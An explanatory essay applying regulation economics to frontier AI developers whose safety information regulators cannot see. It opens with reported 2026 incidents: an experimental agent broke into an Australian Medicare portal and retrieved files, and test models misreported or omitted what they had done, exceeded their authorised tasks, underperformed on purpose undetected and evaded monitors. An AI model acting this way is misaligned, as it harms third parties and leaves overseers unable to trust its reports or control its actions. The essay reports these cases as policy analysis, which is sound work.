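# Regulating frontier AI developers whose safety information the regulator cannot see

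## What does a frontier developer know that its regulator does not?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds AI models at the limit of what current systems can do. The company runs the tests, keeps the logs and pays for the safeguards, so it usually has a better idea than the regulator of how dangerous a model is and what making it safer would cost. Economists call this asymmetric information and have studied it for decades in power companies, telephone monopolies, insurance and pollution control. They ask how a rule-maker who cannot see the facts can get the party who can see them to act on them in the public interest. The regulator can limit the company's choices, let it pick from a menu of options, or make permission depend on evidence.

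### Two cases from 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. The model was running as an agent, able to browse and execute commands by itself, and it found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

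Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. By OpenAI's account, nobody knew about the breach for almost two months, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

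Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI could choose whether to notify at all, though Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. What OpenAI knew also kept changing. In its email of 10 September, it wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials. But the IT-Online version of its 28 September public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

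On the same day as the apology, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when doing so was unsafe. Neither account gives a test score or the passing threshold.

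OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September, to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The fault may be milder now, or OpenAI may have changed the pass mark. An outsider cannot tell without seeing the pass mark and GPT-6.1's scores.

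### Four kinds of missing information

A regulator would most like to know a model's hazard, which is how likely the model is to cause harm once people use it at scale, and how much harm. OpenAI had test results on GPT-6.1 Astra that nobody else had. To that extent, hazard is *private information*, which the developer knows and the regulator cannot observe.

A regulator also cannot see what a developer would give up to reduce the hazard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the GPT-6.1 decision as a trade-off. Mint reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders don't know how much persistence and revenue OpenAI would have had to give up, and OpenAI may not have worked it out either. The cost of monitoring is also private. OpenAI's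 *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the company now monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. A regulator that wanted to require the same of every developer would not know whether this would raise their costs by 1% or 30%.

A developer also knows how much effort it puts into safety, which is a choice that the regulator's rules can change. When the regulator cannot see that choice, economists call the problem moral hazard and distinguish it from the problem of hidden facts. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes into alignment (getting models to do what people intend) had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Outsiders cannot check that figure, and computing power is a poor measure of care anyway. A developer can promise effort and then not deliver it,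 so the regulator has to base rewards and penalties on observable results that depend on effort, such as an accident record or the result of an inspection.

Then there are facts that nobody knows yet. Until some point in August, the Medicare breach was one of them, if OpenAI's account is right. This is *shared ignorance*, and no menu or fee will draw out of a developer what the developer has not found out. Someone has to go and look, by testing, by monitoring, or by releasing the model to a few supervised users before everyone gets it. (Developer and regulator may also disagree about the risk on the same evidence, which is a separate problem.)

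Whether a danger is known only to the developer or to nobody depends partly on how hard the developer looks. OpenAI's own records contained the evidence of the Medicare breach all along. Information Age reports that OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, to search some 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, and that it has notified more than 100 organisations. Monitoring can make discovery much faster. Mint reports that when an agent in a training run got around its offline restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, OpenAI had an alert within 15 minutes and stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A rule that penalises developers for the dangers they know about but not for those they should have found gives them a reason not to look.

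Some of what developers don't know about their own models may also be getting harder to find out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can escape detection when it deliberately underperforms in an evaluation, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructs the model to evade, so they don't show that it tends to do so without instruction. Still, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra. To the extent that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer learns less from testing it, and the private information that a regulator hopes to extract is less useful.

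### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The cards also report weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in November that it had seen regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. But OpenAI published both the GPT-6 Astra card and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released each model, so a regulator that relied on the cards would have read them only after OpenAI had decided to release the models.

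Outside testers get access earlier. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help people misuse biology, describes this process unusually clearly in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one with no biological safeguards, so that SecureBio could measure what the model can do as well as what it will do. On a benchmark of attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, a variant without the system-level filters refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout.

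This outside testing worked as intended. It probably revealed some things that only OpenAI knew and some that neither OpenAI nor outsiders knew, but SecureBio does not say in its summary whether OpenAI already knew of the gap. SecureBio chose its own methods, but it could test only the variants it received and had less than three weeks.

Outside tests can also give less reassuring results than the developer's own. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target depends on) in simulated tests. Both findings can be true, since the tasks differ. A regulator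 that had only OpenAI's tests would not have known that Astra was more likely to carry out these attacks.

Most of this concerns models being prepared for release. The model that entered the Medicare portal never was, so no launch-day card or pre-release test would have covered it. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with standing access, could in principle learn more about such models. The evaluator might see training runs, monitoring alerts, the incident log, and perhaps the safety work that staff proposed and managers rejected. These would show some of the developer's effort, which a test of a finished model hardly does. How much they showed would depend on the access the company gave, and an embedded evaluator who relied on OpenAI's own incident records would have known no more than OpenAI did in July.

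Disclosure is still weakest for incidents. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes a case of unintended AI behaviour that OpenAI discussed publicly only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI said this was because the industry does not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation and deployment.

### Why the developer's interest differs from the public's

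The developer's information advantage would matter little if the developer wanted exactly what the public wants, because the regulator could then leave the decision to the developer. Their interests do overlap. OpenAI decided by itself to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably in part because customers don't like a model that misreports its own work.

They differ because most of the harm falls on other people. Services Australia had to investigate and repair its portal. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weak source, OpenAI is not expected to face legal consequences for the breach.

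Competition widens the gap. Bloomberg describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A developer that delays a release to fix a fault loses customers to its rival. The public loses little when a customer moves to an equally good and equally safe product, so delay is a bigger loss for the developer than for the public.

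Even strict liability law would not close the gap completely, because a firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns (*limited liability*). Suppose a firm worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk for $1 billion would be worth it for the public, but the firm will not buy it because it costs more than the firm expects to lose. A larger firm has more to lose, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But a firm cannot pay damages with its valuation, and the disaster that led to the claim would probably destroy much of that value.

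### The basic vocabulary

The rest of the theory uses a few terms that can be explained with the example of drilling a well. A homeowner wants a well, and her district has only one driller. He knows from earlier jobs whether the rock under her land is soft or hard, but she doesn't. A deep well is worth $10,000 to her and a shallow one $6,000. In soft rock, the deep well costs him $4,000 to drill and the shallow one $2,000. In hard rock, the costs are $9,000 and $4,000.

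The driller's *type* is the value of his private information, here "soft" or "hard". An AI developer's type might be "safe" or "risky". The *first best* is what the homeowner would choose if she knew everything the driller knows. In soft rock she would order the deep well and pay his cost of $4,000. In hard rock the deep well would leave her only $1,000 better off, so she would order the shallow one, also for $4,000.

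Suppose she offers these two deals and lets the driller pick. In soft rock, the deep well earns him nothing. If he pretends the rock is hard, he drills a shallow well for $2,000 and collects $4,000, so he pretends. Her offer violates the *incentive constraint*, the requirement that each type prefer the option meant for it to every other option. To satisfy it, she must raise the price of the deep well to $6,000, so that he also earns $2,000 by being honest. That $2,000 is his *information rent*, the profit he keeps only because she cannot tell his type.

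She also has to meet the *participation constraint*, which means the driller must do at least as well by taking the job as by walking away. For an AI developer, walking away could mean not offering its model in the country. At $4,000 for the shallow well, the hard-rock driller just breaks even and stays. She could instead gamble by offering only a deep well for $4,000. She would save the rent if the rock were soft but have no well if it were hard. With these numbers, she does better with the gamble than with the menu only if she thinks soft rock is more likely than not.

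Under the repaired menu the two types choose differently, which economists call *separation*, and she learns about the rock from the choice. If she offers only a shallow well for $4,000, both types accept and she learns nothing, which is called *pooling*. Pooling is simpler, but she gets the wrong well when the rock is soft.

All this depends on *commitment*, her ability to bind herself to the offer. Once the driller has picked the deep well at $6,000, she knows that the rock is soft and the job costs him $4,000, so she would like to cut the price. If he expects that, he will pick the shallow well from the start, and the menu stops working. A regulator is in the same position when a developer has just revealed that its model is risky, or that safety is cheap.

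### The revelation principle

The homeowner might hope to do better with a more complex procedure than offering two prices, such as several rounds of haggling. There are infinitely many such procedures, but the revelation principle means she doesn't need to try them all. If a rule leads to some outcome when each type of driller acts in his own best interest, she can reach the same outcome by asking the driller his type, under a rule that makes it in his best interest to answer honestly.

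Suppose haggling would end with a deep well for $6,500 if the rock is soft and a shallow well for $4,500 if it is hard. Instead of haggling, she now asks the driller which kind of rock it is and promises him the first deal if he answers "soft" and the second if he answers "hard". A soft-rock driller who lies gets the deal he could have had in the haggling by acting like a hard-rock driller. He had no reason to do that then, so he gains nothing by lying now. The same reasoning applies to the hard-rock driller, and it works for any procedure in place of haggling.

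This greatly narrows a regulator's search, because it need only compare rules that satisfy the incentive and participation constraints. If none of those rules reaches some outcome, no consultation or negotiation will reach it either. For instance, the homeowner cannot have her first best, because any rule that gets her the shallow well in hard rock and the deep one in soft rock has to leave the soft-rock driller at least $2,000. The regulator also does not have to ask the developer for its information directly, since the developer reveals it by choosing from a well-designed menu of options.

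The principle relies on rules that make honesty in companies' interest, not on trust in the companies, and somebody bears the burden of providing that incentive. It assumes that the regulator keeps its promises and that the developer knows its own type. In July 2026, no reward for honest reporting would by itself have revealed the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet found it in its own logs.

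## What does monopoly regulation theory say when the regulator can pay or charge the firm?

In the well example, the homeowner faced one driller and two kinds of rock. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved the same problem for a regulated monopoly, such as a power company, whose cost could lie anywhere in a range. Most later work on regulating firms that know more than the regulator starts from their solution. That solution applies to AI if the developer is hiding what safety costs, but mostly fails if the developer is hiding how much harm its model does to other people.

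### A monopolist with a secret cost

One firm supplies a product, and everyone knows how much customers would buy at each price. Only the firm knows its unit cost c, the cost of making one more unit. The regulator sets the price p and a transfer, either a payment to the firm or a charge on it. It wants to maximise the customers' gain plus w times the firm's profit. If w = 1, the regulator doesn't mind whether a dollar goes to customers or shareholders, while if w = 1/2, it counts a dollar of profit as fifty cents.

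If the regulator knew c, it would set the price equal to c, because any higher price turns away people who would pay more than the product costs to make. It would also leave the firm no profit.

Suppose instead that the regulator has to ask the firm for its unit cost, which is either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Customers buy 10 − p units at price p. If the regulator believes the firm and sets the price equal to the reported cost, a firm that reports $4 sells 6 units. A firm whose cost is really $2 therefore makes $12 by reporting $4 and nothing by telling the truth, so the regulator has to give it $12 to report truthfully. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, state this as a general inequality. The low-cost firm's rent must be at least the high-cost firm's rent plus the difference in unit cost times the number of units the high-cost firm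 sells.

The regulator can therefore reduce the rent by having the high-cost firm sell less. If it raises the high-cost price from $4 to $5, that firm sells 5 units and the low-cost firm's rent falls to $10. With w = 1/2, this $2 cut in rent is worth $1 to the regulator. But when the cost really is $4, one unit that customers valued at about $4.50 goes unsold, a loss of $0.50. The two cases are equally likely, so the gain outweighs the loss. Above $5, each further increase loses more than it gains. The low-cost firm's price stays at $2 because a high-cost firm gains nothing by claiming to have low costs, so changing that price would not reduce the rent.

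### Deriving the pricing rule

The firm's cost can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. F(c) is the probability that the cost is below c, and the density f(c) measures how likely costs near c are. The regulator can find the best price for each cost as follows.

1. Take the types in a narrow band of costs around c, of width d, and let each of them make one more unit. A customer values that unit at p and it costs c to make. The expected gain is (p − c) × f(c) × d.
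2. Any firm with a cost below the band can now earn d more by exaggerating its cost, because it could sell one more unit across a cost gap of d. To keep all these firms honest, the regulator has to raise the rent of each by d.
3. The firm is one of these lower-cost types with probability F(c), and the regulator loses 1 − w on every dollar it hands over. The expected loss is (1 − w) × F(c) × d.
4. At the best price the gain equals the loss. The d cancels, which leaves p(c) = c + (1 − w)F(c)/f(c).

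If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then F(c) = c and f(c) = 1. With w = 1/2, the price is c + c/2, or 1.5c. (The rule works in this form only if the price it gives rises with cost, as 1.5c does.) If customers buy 2 − p units and the firm has no fixed costs, the regulator's menu contains these options, among others:

| Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Transfer to the firm | Firm's profit |
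|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

The regulator pays firms that accept a low price and charges firms that insist on a high one. A firm with a cost of 0.4 could claim a cost of 1 and sell half a unit at 1.5. It would earn 0.55, pay the regulator 0.25 and keep 0.30, which is less than the 0.57 it gets by reporting its true cost.

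At w = 1 the last term of the rule disappears, and the price equals cost for every type. Armstrong and Sappington trace this case to Loeb and Magat, who showed in 1979 that the regulator can achieve it without asking the firm about its costs. The regulator lets the firm choose the price and pays it the whole consumer surplus, which is what the purchases are worth to customers beyond the price they pay. The firm's profit then equals the total gain to society, so the firm picks the price that maximizes that gain. In the example, a firm with a cost of 0.4 charges 0.4 and collects 1.28. The regulator can take some of that back with a flat charge, but a firm with a cost of 1 would leave if the charge were above 0.5. The firm with a cost of 0.4 therefore keeps at least 0.78, compared with 0.57 under the menu for w = 1/2. Armstrong and Sappington add that the scheme requires the regulator to know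 how customers value the product, which becomes a problem when the firm's private information is about harm.

### What the regulator needs to know and be able to do

The Baron–Myerson rule contains F, the regulator's prior beliefs about the firm's costs. *Undominated monopoly regulation* (2024), one of several attempts to do without such beliefs, notes that the best rule depends on the prior. A power regulator can base its prior on decades of accounts, but an AI regulator has little comparable data on what safeguards cost, and last year's figures may not apply to this year's models.

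Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, drop the prior and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between what the regulator gets and what it would have got with full information. If the regulator cares only about customers, that rule is a price cap. If it cares equally about customers and profit, the rule includes a subsidy for each unit sold. These rules are cruder than a full menu, but a regulator with poor data might reasonably prefer them.

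Half of the Baron–Myerson menu also consists of payments to the firm, which many regulators cannot make. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, note that regulators often lack the authority to tax or subsidise, and study price caps for regulators that can do neither. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, study regulators that may charge the firm but not pay it. They give the example of a ferry operator that France subsidised per passenger to run more services to Corsica. The European Commission found the subsidy inadmissible, and the operator had to repay €220 million of state aid.

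A regulator that can charge the firm but not pay it can reward a low price only by not taxing it. Under fairly general conditions, Wei and Zou find that the best policy is no tax up to a benchmark price and, above that, a tax that rises with the price. Sometimes it is best not to intervene at all, because a tax on high prices also raises what customers pay. In one example, all costs are equally likely and a 1% price increase always reduces the firm's sales by the same percentage. With w = 1/2, the regulator should not intervene if that reduction is 3% or less.

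### Letting the firm choose how much of its cost to bear

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never sees the firm's cost, even afterwards. Most utility regulators can read the accounts, but they can't tell whether a firm had high costs because the job was hard or because its managers didn't try. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, address this combination of hidden facts and hidden effort with a menu of cost-sharing contracts. The contracts range from a fixed price, under which the firm keeps every pound it saves, to cost reimbursement, under which the regulator pays the firm's actual costs.

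Suppose a project would cost an efficient firm £95 million and an inefficient one £100 million if nobody tried to save money. Either firm can save £5 million through effort that its managers would dislike as much as losing £1.25 million, or £10 million through effort they would dislike as much as losing £5 million. The regulator thinks the firm is equally likely to be either type and wants to pay as little as possible.

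If the regulator reimburses all costs, neither type of firm tries to cut them, and the regulator pays £97.5 million on average. If it offers only a fixed price, both types save £10 million, but the price has to be £95 million or the inefficient firm will refuse. The efficient firm then makes £5 million.

The regulator can pay less on average by letting the firm choose between two contracts. One pays a fixed price of £92.5 million, and the other pays £48.75 million plus half of the actual cost. The inefficient firm would lose £2.5 million on the fixed price, so it takes the sharing contract, cuts its costs by £5 million and breaks even. The efficient firm makes £2.5 million either way, so adding a few pounds to the fixed price is enough to make it choose that contract. The regulator then pays about £94.4 million on average, less than with either single contract.

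Under the sharing contract, the inefficient firm saves only £5 million when it could have saved £10 million. The regulator accepts this waste because it makes pretending to be inefficient less profitable. In Baron and Myerson's model, the high price for high-cost firms serves the same purpose. Armstrong and Sappington point out that Laffont and Tirole's regulator can instead keep the price equal to the actual cost, with the inefficiency raising that cost.

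How much a menu gains over a plain fixed price is an empirical question. *Incentive regulatory policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) estimated a model of this kind for public transport in French cities. Cost reimbursement did worse than any of the best contracts available to an uninformed regulator. Fixed prices did better, with results between those the theory predicts for a fully informed regulator and for an uninformed one. That suggests a regulator might get much of the benefit just by not reimbursing costs.

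### Ofgem's menu for British energy networks

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a menu of this kind, called the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), in its first round of price controls under the RIIO framework. Each network company submitted a forecast of its spending, and Ofgem compared the forecast with its own view of what the company should need. Ofgem rewarded ambitious forecasts and penalised those that looked inefficient. The comparison also set the incentive rate, which is the share of any later overspend or underspend that falls to the company, so each company in effect chose a contract when it chose its forecast.

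Ofgem dropped the IQI for gas networks and electricity transmission in 2019. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives as the main reason that the menu works only if the regulator's view of costs is independent of the company's. If a company's inflated forecast also raises Ofgem's benchmark, the forecast looks less inflated, and the company may later share in an underspend that reflects the inflated forecast rather than real savings. The trade magazine Utility Week reports that, for companies whose first plan Ofgem had not approved, the benchmark combined Ofgem's own estimates with the companies' resubmitted plans, with more weight on Ofgem's estimates. Ofgem also called the IQI complex and often misunderstood.

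The companies disagreed about how well the IQI had worked. One told Ofgem that it had led to better outcomes than no incentive and asked for a simpler, stronger version. Another respondent saw little evidence that it had made companies submit their most accurate forecasts. Some blamed the way Ofgem had run it, since companies had not seen the detailed design before they submitted their plans. Ofgem replied that publishing the design earlier would not have solved the problems it had identified.

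Under the replacement, the incentive rate depends mainly on how well Ofgem can check a cost. In 2019 Ofgem provisionally assumed a rate of 50% for costs it could estimate independently with high confidence and 15% for the rest, blended into a single rate for each company. A company with 60% of its costs in the high-confidence group would keep 36% of its savings. The lower rate for the other costs limits what a company can gain by inflating forecasts that Ofgem cannot check well, but it also weakens the incentive to save on those items. Ofgem paired these rates with a Business Plan Incentive, which rewards or penalises plans by up to 2% of allowed spending.

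That second scheme kept part of the menu. Ofgem pays an upfront reward to a company whose forecast is below the benchmark, because the company could otherwise hide an expected saving and keep the money later. Companies also fear that admitting to low costs today will bring tighter terms in the next price control, which economists call the ratchet effect. *RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes Ofgem's proposal to use the same two schemes for local electricity distribution. The Business Plan Incentive is still in use in the third round of controls, though the stakes are small. According to Oxera (2025), the results ranged from a penalty of 11.8 basis points (about a tenth of a percentage point) on the return on equity to a reward of the same size, and six of eight companies received a reward.

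Ofgem gave up its menu mainly because its own cost estimates depended too much on what the companies told it. An AI regulator would be in a weaker position because it would regulate a few young companies whose costs change every few months.

### When the developer hides what safety costs

OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors all outside use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools, but it has not said what this costs. A regulator that wanted to require such monitoring would face almost the same problem Baron and Myerson describe, with units of monitoring in place of units of power.

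Suppose the regulator can require anything from no monitoring to 2 units of it. The public benefit of additional monitoring starts at $200 million per unit and falls steadily to zero at 2 units. Monitoring costs the developer between zero and $100 million per unit, with all values equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. Everyone knows that it earns $200 million before paying for monitoring. With w = 1/2, the Baron–Myerson rule tells the regulator to require monitoring up to the point where one more unit would bring a benefit of 1.5 times its cost. These are some of the options on the menu:

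| Developer's cost per unit | Monitoring if the regulator knew the cost | Monitoring under the menu | Licence fee | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 2 | $75 million | $125 million |
| $40 million | 1.6 | 1.4 | $87 million | $57 million |
| $80 million | 1.2 | 0.8 | $123 million | $13 million |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.5 | $150 million | $0 |

The regulator publishes only the monitoring levels and the fees, and each developer picks the option meant for it. The rent goes to developers with low safety costs. In a sense they should get it, because a developer that finds a cheaper way to monitor its models keeps part of the saving.

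The regulator also never has to pay anyone, because it rewards stricter monitoring with a lower fee. This avoids the problem of subsidies as long as developers earn enough to pay the fees and the regulator knows roughly what they earn. If it doesn't know, a fee of $150 million could drive out a useful developer with high costs and modest revenue.

In the last row, a developer with high monitoring costs has to provide only half a unit, although a fully informed regulator would have required a whole one. When a power regulator distorts a price to save rent, customers buy a bit less power, but here the public gets less protection, and the people harmed may have no connection to the developer. The regulator could require at least one unit from every developer. Pretending to have high costs would then be more profitable, so the developer with a cost of $40 million would keep about $65 million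 instead of $57 million. The added protection may well be worth the extra money.

If the regulator can audit what the firm spends on monitoring, it can also offer the firm Laffont and Tirole's choice between a fixed allowance and shared costs. Either way, it must be able to check that the monitoring happens.

### When the developer hides the harm

The menu works because a unit of monitoring costs some developers more than others. Now suppose all developers have the same costs and revenues, and their models differ only in how much they harm other people.

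A full release earns the developer $100 million and creates $400 million in total value, including the developer's profit but not subtracting any harm. A limited release earns it $60 million and creates $150 million in total value. A safe model causes no harm, while a risky one causes $1 billion of harm at full release and $100 million at limited release. The regulator would like safe models to be released fully and risky ones to get only a limited release.

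The regulator might charge a fee for full release. With a fee of $30 million, the developer makes $70 million from a full release and $60 million from a limited one, so it chooses the full release whether its model is safe or risky, because the harm doesn't reduce its profit. With a fee of $50 million, both types of developer choose the limited release. Offering more combinations of fee and deployment scale doesn't help, because both types rank them in the same order and so pick the same one.

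The same result follows from Armstrong and Sappington's inequality, in which the low-cost firm's rent exceeds the high-cost firm's by the difference in cost times the quantity. If the difference in cost is zero, so is the difference in rent. The regulator then pays nothing for the developer's information and doesn't get it. The revelation principle implies that interviews, negotiations and sworn statements won't do better unless lying has consequences that depend on the truth.

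So the regulator has to treat both types alike. If 20% of models are risky, a full release for all is worth $200 million on average and a limited release for all is worth $130 million, so the regulator should allow the full release. If it could tell the types apart, the average would be $330 million. When more than about 28% of models are risky, a limited release for all is better.

Loeb and Magat's scheme fails for a similar reason. The regulator would have to pay the developer the full social value of its release, which it cannot calculate without knowing the harm.

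Some harms do reduce a developer's profit. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, separate the harm an AI system does to its own users from the harm it does to everyone else. In their basic model, users pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer bears the cost of that harm through a lower price, but doesn't bear the cost of harm to others. A danger that only the developer knows about doesn't lower the price until users find out. OpenAI presumably had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but much less commercial reason to worry about files on an Australian government portal.

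More dangerous models may also be more profitable, because both danger and profit can increase with capability. Suppose a full release adds $80 million to the profit from a risky model and $40 million to the profit from a safe one. If the regulator charges $60 million for a full release, the developer of the risky model pays and releases it to everyone, while the developer of the safe model settles for a limited release. The regulator wants the opposite, but no other fee would achieve it, because the risky type would pay any fee that the safe type would pay. Although the types differ in what they would pay, the regulator can't use that difference and again does best to treat them alike.

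In a close parallel from monopoly theory, *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (Lewis and Sappington, 1988) models a firm that knows more about demand than the regulator does. When each additional unit is cheaper to make than the last, the regulator would like to set a lower price when demand is high. Armstrong and Sappington explain that in many cases no menu of prices and payments can get the firm to go along with this, so the regulator sets one price for all levels of demand and gains nothing from the firm's knowledge.

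### Can the regulator make the developer indifferent?

The ranking argument has one exception. In the earlier case, a full release adds $40 million to the developer's profit whatever its type. If the regulator sets the fee at exactly $40 million, the developer makes $60 million from either release. It has no financial reason to prefer one, so it might as well choose the one that is better for the public. In theory, the regulator gets its first-best outcome.

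Economists often assume that an indifferent party does as asked, and in many models this is harmless. In Laffont and Tirole's menu, a few extra pounds made the efficient firm, otherwise indifferent, prefer the fixed price, while the inefficient firm still preferred the sharing contract. Here, extra money makes both types prefer the same option. If the fee is a dollar too low, every model gets a full release, whether risky or safe, and if it is a dollar too high, none does. To set the fee correctly, the regulator would need to know the developer's profit to the dollar, and profit is also private information.

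Even a perfect fee would not account for the developer's other goals. A company may care about market share, the price of its next funding round or beating a rival by a week, and any of these would lead a financially indifferent developer to choose full release. Such a developer also has no financial reason to find out how dangerous its model is, because testing costs money and the result doesn't affect its profit.

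The idea is easier to defend if the people who run AI companies care somewhat about the harm their products do, as they presumably do. Suppose the developer acts as if it bore 1% of the harm. A full release of a risky model does $900 million more harm than a limited one, so the developer counts an additional $9 million against full release. Any fee between $31 million and $40 million then separates the types, so the regulator doesn't have to set the fee at one exact amount.

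But a range of $9 million is narrow when the regulator can only guess at the developer's profit. Suppose it knows only that a full release adds between $20 million and $60 million. If the developer bears 1% of the harm, no single fee works across that range. If it bears 5%, a risky full release costs it an additional $45 million, and any fee between $15 million and $20 million works. Bearing part of the harm is enough if the developer's share costs it at least $40 million, the difference between the highest and lowest profit the regulator considers possible.

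A regulator that wants to use fees and deployment limits to separate safe developers from risky ones therefore needs a wider release to be worth less to a developer with a riskier model. Developers' good intentions may have some of this effect, but the regulator can't measure them, and competition may weaken them. The regulator could create a stronger effect through legal liability, which makes a developer pay when harm occurs, up to the value of its assets.

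## What can a regulator achieve by only limiting the developer's choices?

A regulator that can neither charge nor pay a developer can still restrict what the developer may do. For example, it might limit how widely a new model is released and let the developer choose anything within that limit. Economists call this delegation, and they call the remaining choices the delegation set, or *permitted set*. Amador and Bagwell trace the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*. Holmström considered a superior who relies on a better-informed subordinate with somewhat different aims, and who cannot tie payments to the subordinate's actions. The superior fixes the permitted set, and the subordinate learns the facts and picks the option it prefers.

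The regulator hopes the developer's choice will reflect what the developer knows. That happens only if developers with safer models want wider releases than developers with riskier ones, a condition that fees also depend on. If every developer wants the widest release it can get, they will all choose the limit, and the outcome will be the same as if the regulator had set the scale of release itself.

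### A worked example

Holmström and his successors wrote about organisations, monopolies and legislatures. This example illustrates their model with an AI developer, which they did not discuss.

Let s measure how safe a model is, from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), with all values equally likely. The developer learns s from its tests, but the regulator doesn't. The public wants a deployment scale equal to s, so that a dangerous model reaches hardly anyone. The developer can release a model at a scale above 1, which is more widely than the public would want for even the safest model. It wants a scale of s + 0.2, because it collects the revenue while other people bear most of the harm. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the actual scale and s, so a gap of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

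The regulator could ignore the developer and set one scale for all models. The best single scale is 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

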